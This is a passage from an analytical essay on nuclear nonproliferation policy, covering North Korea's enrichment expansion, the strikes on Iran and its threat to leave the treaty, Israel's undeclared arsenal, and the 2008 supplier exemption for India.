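North Korea has expanded its enrichment capacity considerably in 2026. In a report dated 28 August, the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing photographs of Kim's June visit with satellite images of the building under construction. The plant can hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January.

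In 2010 North Korean engineers told Hecker that their 2,000 centrifuges were arranged in six cascades. If the new cascades are the same size, 28 of them would contain more than 9,000 centrifuges. This estimate is rough because the new cascades' size and performance are unknown.

North Korea then began another extension of the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October, Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's board (The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026)). By early December it had also begun a large building next to the main reactor. *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) links this construction to Kim's call for more nuclear material. These findings come from satellite images and published photographs, which show buildings much more clearly than output.

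Trump said during his visit to Asia in November that he was eager to meet Kim again. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reported that North Korea had not replied by 19 November. Kim's stated conditions are that the United States drop its "hostile policy" and respect North Korea's status as a nuclear state. Meeting the second condition would mean accepting the result of North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty, which treaty members have avoided doing since 2003.

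### Attacks on Iran's inspected sites

Iran joined the treaty in 1970 and is still a member. It secretly built its first enrichment plant with technology from the Khan network, and accepted inspections there after an opposition group exposed the work in 2002. A 2015 agreement with six powers limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021.

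On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq, another treaty member, in 1981, but the 2025 campaign was far larger and involved the United States, a nuclear-weapon state that helps run the treaty.

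The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium and cost the inspectors most of what they knew. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, so

440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6

This matches Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. By the standard formula for enrichment work, enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons. Iran would still need working centrifuges to finish the enrichment, and would then have to build a weapon.

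Inspectors have not been able to check this stock since the bombing. Shortly before the war, Iran told them about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and they were due to visit it on the day the attacks began. The IAEA now says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency in late June 2025. A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Between June and November, inspectors visited only one site, the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr, in September.

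### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, 8 abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. After the 2006 referral, the council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed sanctions. It is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China can veto any measure and have said the referral has no legal basis (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)).

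Iranian officials call the referral circular. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi complained that the United States and Israel had attacked inspected sites, disrupted verification, and then used the disruption as a pretext. The complaint has some merit for the period since June 2025, because no state can easily admit inspectors to a site that another country is threatening to bomb. But the board found Iran non-compliant the day before the first attack, and the bombing cannot excuse a failure to explain the uranium traces behind that finding. The traces were at sites that Iran had never declared, as Liechtenstein (2026) explains in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, and Western officials think the traces could be evidence of a weapons programme that ended in 2003.

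Whether inspectors get access is also partly Iran's choice. Iran's ambassador said the attacks had made access "materially impossible", but President Masoud Pezeshkian told an American broadcaster two weeks later that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Western governments cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains. Iran is evidently withholding inspections to use in negotiations, although its fear of another attack is also reasonable.

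### Iran's threat to leave

The campaign to withdraw grew after the referral. In September, members of Iran's parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to its presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 31 October, Trump said the United States still had one or two targets to "deal with", including an underground nuclear site. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints and oversees the supreme leader, responded to such threats on 12 November by calling a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity" (Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026)). It also urged the authorities to build the necessary means of deterrence, according to Diao and Shadati's *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026).

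On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that members had registered several bills to leave the NPT and would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed (RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026)). The decision belongs to the Supreme National Security Council, and the supreme leader has the final say. The council's secretary, Mohsen Rezaei, has said that Iran might leave if the fighting resumes. By late November Iran had not given notice of withdrawal.

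Iran could make a better case under Article X than North Korea did. Two nuclear-armed states have bombed its inspected facilities, which is more plainly an extraordinary event related to the treaty than a military exercise is. But leaving would also carry heavy costs:

- Under the nuclear exporters' 1992 rule, Russia, which supplies the fuel for Bushehr, should make no significant new sales to Iran.
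- The United States and Israel would probably treat a notice of withdrawal as a reason to attack again, and three months is ample time to do it.
- Iran would risk losing diplomatic support from Russia and China, neither of which favours an exit, as Melnikova (2026), in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, writes.

Leaving would also gain Iran little in the short term, because it already keeps inspectors away from the sites that matter. The threat to leave is useful in negotiations only until Iran carries it out. In January 2020, for instance, its foreign minister said Iran would consider leaving if European governments sent its case to the Security Council. These are good reasons to expect Iran to stay for now, but a new attack could quickly change its leaders' minds.

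Other governments will notice that North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and was bombed twice. This comparison makes withdrawal look somewhat safer than it is. North Korea could already devastate Seoul with conventional artillery, and it has a border and a defence treaty with China. Iran also had a long record of hiding nuclear work, and it enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which no civil programme of its size needed. Still, treaty membership and inspections did not protect Iran, which weakens one argument for staying in.

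### Proposals to make withdrawal costlier

North Korea's exit led France and Germany to each propose ways to close the gap in 2004. Other members and independent experts added further proposals over the next decade.

| Proposal | Effect if North Korea had been subject to it | Effect on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Return equipment and material that foreign suppliers provided | Small, because it built the plutonium reactor itself | Small, because its centrifuges came from smugglers and its own factories |
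| Keep inspections on everything acquired as a member, permanently | Large on paper, but it had already expelled the inspectors | Large if Iran let them in |
| Hold an automatic Security Council review of any notice | Small, because China opposed punishment in 2003 | Small while Russia and China protect it |
| Treat withdrawal after a breach as a threat to peace, with penalties agreed in advance | Potentially large | Potentially large |

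Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, developed the last of these ideas. He wanted the Security Council to adopt a general resolution before the next crisis. Under it, a state that gave notice of withdrawal after the IAEA had found it in breach would have to accept continued inspections and would automatically lose military cooperation. Agreeing on the rule in advance makes sense because a country's friends find it harder to oppose a rule when they do not yet know which country it will affect.

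The Security Council partly addressed withdrawal in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state that leaves remains responsible for earlier breaches. It also encouraged suppliers to write into their contracts a right to demand their exports back, and urged them to require inspections that would continue after a buyer left the treaty. But it set no automatic penalty, and a permanent member can still veto a response, however promptly the Council meets.

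Treaty members made less progress, as the 2010 review conference recorded their disagreement and left withdrawal out of its action plan, and no later conference has agreed on a final document. Many non-aligned states, including Iran, regard withdrawal as a sovereign right and see new conditions as a way to amend the treaty without going through the amendment process. They also object that the proposals would add to the burdens of states that joined but place none on India, Pakistan and Israel. The nuclear-weapon states were not ideal advocates for the proposals either. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, seven months before North Korea's exit, under an "extraordinary events" clause almost identical to the one North Korea used.

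A formal amendment has almost no chance of passing and would bind only the states that ratified it, so a state planning to leave could refuse to ratify it.

The 2015 agreement with Iran got around the veto differently. Any participant could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief from the sanctions but not their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China say the step was invalid and refuse to apply the sanctions, so the procedure got around the veto but did not ensure enforcement. It also depended on Iran's agreement, which Iran gave in exchange for relief. A state offered nothing in return would have no reason to agree.

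Supply contracts have been more practical. Russia fuels Bushehr on condition that Iran sends the spent fuel back, so the plutonium in it does not accumulate in Iran. Nobody can return a power station, but a supplier can take back spent fuel year by year while the customer is still a member, and can stop deliveries if the customer gives notice of withdrawal.

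## Tolerating an undeclared arsenal: Israel

Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967, a year before the nonproliferation treaty opened for signature. The United States tried for most of the 1960s to prevent an Israeli bomb. In 1969 President Richard Nixon decided to accept one, as long as Israel kept it secret.

### Eight visits to Dimona

Israel built the Dimona complex under a secret 1957 agreement with France. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, describe how Israel also concealed a six-storey underground plant there for separating plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. When American officials discovered the site in late 1960, Israel told them it was for research. One American intelligence report that December mentioned a separation plant, but the finding was missing from later estimates, for reasons nobody has explained. Until at least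 1967, analysts assumed that Israel had yet to decide whether to build one.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy demanded that American scientists visit Israel's reactor at Dimona twice a year. The frequency mattered because Israel could get the most weapons material by unloading the reactor every six months. Kennedy warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information. Levi Eshkol, the new prime minister, took more than six weeks to answer, then agreed to regular visits but not to two a year. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified records, six annual visits followed between 1964 and 1969. Two earlier visits had taken place in 1961 and 1962.

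Staff at Dimona spent weeks before each visit hiding the underground plant and disguising other equipment. The table compares Israel's progress, as Cohen and Burr reconstruct it, with the visitors' reports.

| Year | What Israel did | What the American team reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Completed the separation plant | "No near term possibility" of a weapons programme |
| 1966 | Began producing weapons-grade plutonium | No sign of weapons work, but a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium |
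| 1967 | Assembled two or three devices | No separation plant at Dimona, finished or under construction |

The last report was wrong even though Washington had received a good tip. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on claims from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished, or nearly finished, a separation plant at Dimona. The team visited Dimona six weeks later, and it is unclear whether anyone had told its members about the claims.

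Better scientists would not have solved the problem, because the visitors were guests who had no right to choose where they went and could not audit Israel's nuclear material the way inspectors later audited South Africa's. An official at the US Atomic Energy Commission had warned in 1963 that such visits could not rule out military use. After the 1969 visit, participants complained that their own government would not support a real inspection. American intelligence analysts did much better than the visitors. In January 1963 they estimated, based largely on what the reactor could produce, that Israel would have a very limited nuclear capability by 1967 or 1968.

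### The Nixon–Meir understanding

Since the mid-1960s Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter jets to Israel, asked Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin what the word meant. Rabin personally thought a state introduced a weapon by testing it or publicly acknowledging it, while Warnke thought having all the parts was enough. Burr and Cohen (2014) recount that the two governments completed the sale, each keeping its own interpretation.

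Nixon's officials reopened the question in the spring of 1969. They agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and stop its weapons work, but disagreed about how hard to push. The State Department wanted to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted firm demands from the start. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, argued that without pressure the United States would be joining "a conspiracy with Israel".

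Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, set out the case for tolerance in a July draft, *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (Kissinger, 1969). He admitted that accepting a secret arsenal would leave the United States with an "indefensible record" and that Israel could still reveal it indirectly. But he doubted that the United States could control the programme, and thought Washington might at least persuade Israel to keep the weapons secret. He reasoned that secrecy would serve American interests because an Israeli bomb would have international consequences only once it became public knowledge.

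Nixon refused to use the Phantoms as leverage, so American officials had little to press Rabin with when they questioned him on 29 July. Rabin gave no answers and left the matter for Prime Minister Golda Meir, who met Nixon alone on 26 September. No record of their conversation has surfaced. When officials asked for the minutes, Kissinger wrote that he had never seen any.

Historians have inferred the terms from later documents. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) suggests that Meir promised no test, no declaration and no visible weapons, and that the White House in return stopped pressing Israel. In October Rabin assured Washington that Israel would not become a nuclear power. In February 1970 he told Kissinger that, in light of the September conversation, Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without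 telling the officials who arranged them, and one was still trying to schedule a visit that June. By 1975 American intelligence was convinced that Israel had the bomb, but the State Department was refusing to tell Congress that this was certain.

This conduct closely fits the inferred bargain. Nixon's reasons are harder to establish, because he overruled most of his senior advisers and left almost nothing in writing.

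### What opacity means and whom it helps

Opacity is Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Israel also acknowledges no tests and displays no weapons. The policy differs from ordinary secrecy because other governments have long believed the weapons exist. The United States helps maintain it by not officially acknowledging them either. Under Rabin's definition, Israel has not "introduced" nuclear weapons even if it has about 90 warheads.

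Israel gets a deterrent that its enemies believe in and avoids a public quarrel with its main arms supplier. In *Israel*, Cohen treats the country's commitment to caution and constraint as its most distinctive feature as a nuclear power. Washington did not have to choose between Israel and the treaty. It also hoped to avoid the reaction the CIA had forecast in 1963, that an Israeli bomb would turn Arab anger on the United States and drive Arab governments towards the Soviet Union.

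Arab governments benefited too, although few would have said so. After an open Israeli test, their publics would have expected them to build a bomb, find a nuclear-armed protector or admit that they could do neither, whereas rumours put less pressure on them. Kennedy had hoped to ease Arab fears by telling Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, what the visitors to Dimona found. Eshkol asked him not to. In a message reprinted in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, Kennedy complied but argued that settling such fears would make other states in the area less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Given what the visitors missed, their findings would have falsely reassured Nasser.

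Concealment also gave Israel some leverage over the United States. Miller (2018), in *North Korea and the Problem of Managing Emerging Nuclear Powers*, argues that an ally whose bomb Washington wants hidden can threaten to reveal it. In his account, Israel hinted that it might do so early in the October 1973 war, which helped persuade Washington to resupply it with conventional arms. How much Israel meant to signal is disputed, and the Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria gave Nixon a separate, strong reason to act. Miller also points to a dilemma that the political scientists Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou described in 1996: helping a new nuclear state make its weapons safer may be sensible, but it also makes the arsenal look legitimate.

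### Similar bargains with South Africa and Pakistan

In *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (2014), Or Rabinowitz argues that the Reagan administration struck deals with South Africa and Pakistan in 1981 that were similar to the 1969 understanding with Israel. This challenged the view of many historians that the understanding was a favour to one close friend. Rabinowitz and Miller developed the argument in *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (2015), using declassified documents and interviews. They found that the United States first tried to stop all three countries from getting the bomb. When that failed, it bargained to prevent nuclear tests, public declarations, the assembly of weapons or transfers to other states.

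The Pakistani terms are the best documented. A caption in a National Security Archive collection lists the limits that Reagan gave Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, in December 1982. According to an American memorandum in another of the archive's collections, Reagan wrote to Zia in September 1984 to rule out enrichment above 5 per cent.

| State | Main limits | How well they held |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | No test, no declaration, no visible weapons | No acknowledged test or declaration since 1969 |
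| South Africa | No test | Never tested, and disclosed its bombs only after dismantling them |
| Pakistan | No assembly or test of a device, no transfer of device technology, no breach of safeguards, no uninspected reprocessing, no enrichment above 5 per cent | Made weapons-grade uranium despite the limit, and tested in 1998 after India did |

Israel may have tested a nuclear weapon once. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean between Africa and Antarctica. Many analysts suspect an Israeli test, but a White House panel thought the signal was probably not from an explosion, and the question remains open.

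South Africa kept its side of the bargain, which was easy because its strategy was already to stay silent. American pressure probably mattered more in 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted the test shafts in the Kalahari and several governments warned South Africa not to use them.

The bargain with Pakistan largely failed. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* explains that Washington hoped a close relationship would discourage a test. Pakistan held off for years, but it crossed the enrichment limit long before it tested, and Khan was already selling centrifuge technology abroad.

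Rabinowitz and Miller show convincingly that American officials still cared about proliferation after a friendly state had the bomb, but it is less clear how much they were prepared to sacrifice to limit it. In *Article Review Forum 68*, Maddux (2017) introduces several scholars' responses to the study. Julia Macdonald suspects that Washington would have pressed harder if these states had been less useful, for instance by making the sale of Phantom jets conditional on Israel signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, saying of American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

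The understanding with Israel also seems to have lacked the ban on transfers that Reagan later put to Pakistan. Israel discussed missile sales with South Africa in 1975, and a South African military paper from that year recommended acquiring nuclear-armed Jericho missiles. *Israel and the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2004) finds that this paper lends credibility to claims that Israel offered warheads.

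### The promise of a Middle East zone

In 1974, Iran and Egypt first proposed a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and in 1990 Egypt widened the proposal to cover chemical and biological weapons. The proposal became part of the treaty's central bargain in 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period.

Arab members were reluctant to make the treaty permanent while Israel stayed outside it. Supporters of indefinite extension already had the majority they needed, but they wanted to avoid a divisive vote. The United States, Russia and Britain therefore sponsored a resolution calling on all states in the Middle East to join the treaty, accept comprehensive safeguards and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The resolution did not name Israel. Members adopted it alongside the extension, and in 2000 they described it as part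 of the basis on which they had extended the treaty without a vote.

Arab governments could not take back the extension when no progress on the zone followed. In 2010 members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but the organisers never convened it, and Egypt walked out of a treaty meeting in 2013 in protest. A draft final document at the 2015 Review Conference would have required the UN secretary-general to convene the conference by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft, objecting that the deadline would apply even if the region's states had not agreed on terms, and the review conference ended without a final document. The UN General Assembly then set up its own yearly conference on the zone, which first met in 2019 and which Israel and the United States have not attended.

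The charge of double standards is hard to answer. The United States has bombed inspected sites in Iran, a treaty member, while helping to shield Israel's uninspected arsenal. Egypt has refused to join the treaty banning chemical weapons or sign an Additional Protocol, citing Israel's position in both cases. Egypt may have other reasons for refusing, and no Arab state has left the nonproliferation treaty. But an American policy meant to protect the regime has given its members a lasting reason to reject stronger rules.

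### Whether pressure would have produced an open arsenal

Defenders of tolerance reply that by 1969 the choice was between a hidden Israeli bomb and an open one. Israel had already assembled devices, and its leaders saw them as insurance against another Holocaust. If Washington had withheld the Phantoms, Israel would have had fewer conventional weapons, more reason to rely on nuclear ones and less reason to keep quiet about them. Brands thinks American policy may have helped prevent a more open arsenal and the instability it could have caused.

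India's open tests in 1998 give this reply some support, because they made further restraint politically very difficult for Pakistan. No Arab state could have answered an Israeli test in 1970 as quickly as Pakistan answered India's, but several could have started nuclear weapons programmes or asked Moscow for protection.

Still, nobody applied real pressure in 1969. It might have produced a signature and inspections, or at least a limit on the arsenal, though it was unlikely to make Israel give up devices it already had. Kennedy's threat had won access to Dimona six years earlier, and Kissinger suggested in his July draft that the Phantoms might win Israel's signature, since he thought the treaty was loose enough to let weapons research continue.

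Miller would prefer Washington to stop asking for secrecy and offer sanctions relief in return for public limits on testing, transfers and arsenal size. This approach seems better suited to North Korea, which already boasts of its weapons. Israel would have to admit to its arsenal before it could accept a public cap, and it faces no sanctions that Washington could lift.

### Imitation in Egypt, Iraq and Iran

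If tolerance worked as Kissinger hoped, Israel's neighbours should have felt less need for a bomb of their own.

Egypt is the best case for this view. Nasser threatened in the 1960s to match any Israeli bomb, and Egypt fought Israel in 1967 and 1973, yet it never built a serious weapons programme. It ratified the treaty in 1981, when its leaders had little doubt that Israel had nuclear weapons. An open Israeli test would have made ratification much harder to defend at home. But Egypt was also poor, the Soviet Union had refused to help it get a bomb, and by 1981 it was at peace with Israel and receiving large amounts of American aid.

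Iraq is a counterexample. Brands and David Palkki studied Iraqi records captured after the 2003 invasion and found that Saddam Hussein had wanted a bomb partly to deter an Israeli nuclear strike, which he expected would let Arab armies fight a long conventional war against Israel. Israel's silence about its arsenal did not prevent this, because Saddam assumed the arsenal existed. His other motives included ambitions in the Gulf and rivalry with Iran.

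Iran's nuclear work was at first a response more to Iraq than to Israel. Iraq attacked Iran in 1980 and used chemical weapons against its troops, and Iran began its secret centrifuge programme in 1985, during the war. Israel and the United States became more important as enemies after Iraq's defeat in 1991. By then Israel's policy of opacity could hide very little, because Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, had given a British newspaper photographs of the inside of the plant in 1986.

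Counting Syria, which had a secret reactor, at least three states in the region sought a route to the bomb after 1969. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) groups all three as states whose nuclear ambitions did not produce a weapon. Israeli air strikes, war, inspections and sanctions did far more to stop them than Israel's silence about its arsenal. That silence may have made it easier for governments that had little desire for a bomb, such as Egypt's, to go without one, but it did not restrain those that wanted one badly.

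Early in 2025, Cohen and Burr suggested that Iran might be copying Israel's strategy of the 1960s by moving close to a weapon without testing one. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that June.

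## Trading with a state outside the treaty: the 2008 exemption for India

The United States kept quiet about Israel's arsenal, but it could not do the same for India, which had tested openly in 1998. By 2005 the Bush administration also wanted India as a partner in balancing China, so the two governments negotiated a public bargain. India would keep its weapons and open part of its civil nuclear programme to inspectors, and the nuclear exporters would exempt it from the 1992 rule that had cut it off from nuclear trade.

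### The 2005 statement and the separation plan

The *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, issued in Washington on 18 July 2005, announced the bargain. Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to the exporters' rules, on the grounds that India was "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology". Singh agreed to separate India's civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards and tighten export controls.

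Singh was under pressure to agree because India's mines could not supply enough uranium for its power reactors. Foreign Policy In Focus, an American think tank, quotes an unnamed Indian official who told the BBC that "we were desperate" and that the fuel would last only until the end of 2006.

India published its plan for dividing its nuclear programme in March 2006. It offered to open 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building to inspectors, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). *Nuclear separation plan*, by the journalist Varadarajan (2006), lists them.

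| Power reactors | Number | Position under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2 | 4 | Already under inspection |
| Kudankulam 1–2 | 2 | Supplied by Russia, which had to require inspection anyway |
| Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 8 | Newly opened in stages between 2007 and 2014 |
| Madras 1–2, Tarapur 3–4, Kaiga 1–4 | 8 | Closed to inspectors |

The ministry calculated that the share of reactor capacity under inspection would rise from 19 to 65 per cent by 2014. India conceded less than that increase suggests, because without the deal it could have kept inspectors out of only eight of the 14 reactors to be inspected, and those eight had about a quarter of the total capacity.

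India also left out its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and claimed the sole right to decide which future reactors count as civil. But it agreed that in 2010 it would close CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 test.

The number of reactors was a poor measure of how much the plan would restrain India's weapons programme, because some kinds of facility are more dangerous than others. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that American experts made this point at the time. India makes most of its weapons plutonium in small dedicated reactors, and the plan affected only one of these, CIRUS.

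### The Hyde Act and the safeguards agreement

American law required a country in India's position to have comprehensive safeguards before it could receive nuclear exports. Congress made an exception in December 2006 with the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006 (the Hyde Act). The House approved the final bill by 330 to 59, and the Senate agreed without a recorded vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*.

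Before using the exception, the president had to determine that seven conditions had been met. Two of these were that India and the IAEA had completed the steps towards a permanent safeguards agreement, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had agreed by consensus to let its members supply India. The exception would lapse if India exploded another nuclear device. The president also had to report to Congress every year on whether imported uranium had affected the rate at which India built weapons.

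The Hyde Act of 2006 made it American policy to encourage India not to increase its production of weapon material. But President Bush wrote in his *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy* (2006) that approving the act did not mean he was adopting its policy statements.

The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August 2008. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh*, Singh (2008) welcomed the decision as good for India and the world. The agreement is item-specific. Once India lists a facility, inspections continue until India and the agency agree that it is no longer usable for nuclear work, according to an American government summary reprinted in Scoop's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*. India also reserved the right to take "corrective measures" if other countries cut off its fuel. Squassoni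 noted that nobody had clarified what these measures were, and critics feared that India might use them to withdraw reactors from inspection.

### Three days in Vienna

The NSG then had 45 members, and any of them could block the exemption. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reported that almost half of them proposed about 50 amendments to an American draft in August 2008. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition. They wanted trade to stop if India tested again, and a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption without such conditions.

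The group met again on 4 September. *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008) reports that France, Russia, Britain and Japan backed the exemption, and that only seven countries were still holding out by the end of the first day. India's foreign minister then issued a statement repeating India's promise to continue its moratorium on testing (Mukherjee, 2008, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*). The chief American negotiator said the statement gave the talks momentum.

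Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted the exemption longest, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. China reportedly encouraged the last objectors and asked for a third round of talks. Bush reportedly telephoned President Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation stayed away from the final session. On 6 September the German chair announced a consensus.

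The objectors also had a practical reason to give way on enrichment and reprocessing. Members were already negotiating a rule, adopted in 2011, to limit such sales to states in the treaty. But pressure probably mattered more. A country that blocked the exemption alone would have angered Washington, Delhi and most of the large exporters to defend a principle. One diplomat told Reuters that "a lot of us felt pressured" and that the decision met with complete silence.

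### What India promised

*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists steps that India had "voluntarily taken" and allows NSG members to sell India nuclear goods for use in inspected civil facilities.

| Subject | India's commitment | What India did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Safeguards and an Additional Protocol for civil facilities | Access to its weapons facilities |
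| Testing | To continue its own moratorium | To sign the test-ban treaty |
| Weapon material | Readiness to work towards a treaty ending production | To stop or limit production in the meantime |
| Sensitive technology | Not to supply enrichment or reprocessing to states without it | To limit its own plants |
| Export controls | To follow the NSG's lists and guidelines | To accept a penalty for lapses |

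Most of these commitments continued existing Indian policy. The main new ones were the safeguards and the Additional Protocol.

WILPF argued that the exemption violated Article I of the nonproliferation treaty, which bans helping others to make nuclear weapons. Inspected fuel and reactors do not directly help India make weapons, so this argument depends on whether they help indirectly. WILPF had a stronger case when it cited a 1995 decision by treaty members that new supply arrangements should require comprehensive safeguards. The exemption plainly contradicted that decision, but it was lawful because the treaty itself requires safeguards only on the goods supplied.

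### Would another test end the trade?

The exemption contains no provision for ending trade after an Indian test. If a member thinks that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the group must meet and decide by consensus, as usual. However, the exemption is "based on" India's commitments, including its moratorium on testing, and governments drew different conclusions from this.

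New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested a nuclear weapon. Ireland and Japan issued similar statements. The same day, Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, hailed the end of India's nuclear isolation and mentioned no conditions. According to Srivastava, India thought a Chinese or Pakistani test might one day force it to test too, in which case it would explain its reasons and leave its suppliers to decide whether to stop supplying it.

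The bilateral agreement with the United States, published in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), is also vague on this point and does not mention tests. Either side can end the agreement on a year's notice, but both must consider whether a changed security environment or another state's actions lay behind the dispute. The United States can demand its goods back but must pay for them. Washington also promised to support an Indian fuel reserve to last the lifetime of the reactors, and to look for other suppliers if deliveries stopped.

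The Bush administration told a congressional committee that these fuel promises were not meant to shield India from the consequences of a nuclear test. The committee published the answer four days before the NSG's decision, and Singh's opponents accused his government of misleading them. Congress approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. It entered into force on 6 December 2008, according to the U.S. and Indian governments' *Arrangements and Procedures*.

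If India tested a nuclear weapon, American law would stop American nuclear exports to it unless the president intervened. Other exporters could continue, because any one of them could block a collective cut-off. New Zealand and Ireland sell India neither reactors nor uranium, so a cut-off by them would do it little harm. Japan has more to withhold, and it attached a similar warning to its 2016 nuclear agreement with India. The threat of a cut-off also weakens as India adds suppliers and builds up reserves.

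### The predictions compared with the record

Supporters expected the deal to bring India into what Gregory Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA, called the "nonproliferation mainstream" (*US Ambassador Gregory L. Schulte remarks on nuclear cooperation with India*, 2008). Critics thought India had given up too little. Robert Einhorn, a former American nonproliferation official, said in testimony published by CSIS, a Washington research centre, that India got "virtually all that they wanted" while the American gains were mostly speculative.

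| Side | Prediction | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Inspectors would eventually cover about 90 per cent of facilities | Not yet, and at most 73 per cent of reactor capacity |
| Supporters | India would improve its export controls | Largely correct |
| Supporters | Nuclear power would expand greatly | Capacity has roughly doubled, far short of the plans |
| Critics | India would build more weapons | Correct, but the deal's part in it is doubtful |
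| Critics | Pakistan would demand equal treatment | Correct |
| Critics | The treaty would weaken | Suppliers relaxed their standards, but no member left over the deal |

At most about 73 per cent of India's nuclear capacity was open to international inspection in early 2026. India had about 8.8 gigawatts in total, of which 2.4 gigawatts came from the eight reactors it kept closed to inspectors. The share is lower if any of the newer reactors are also closed. India did carry out its 2006 plan to place 14 reactors under inspection. In 2014 it ratified its Additional Protocol and arranged to bring the last two under inspection, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014).

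### More fuel than reactors

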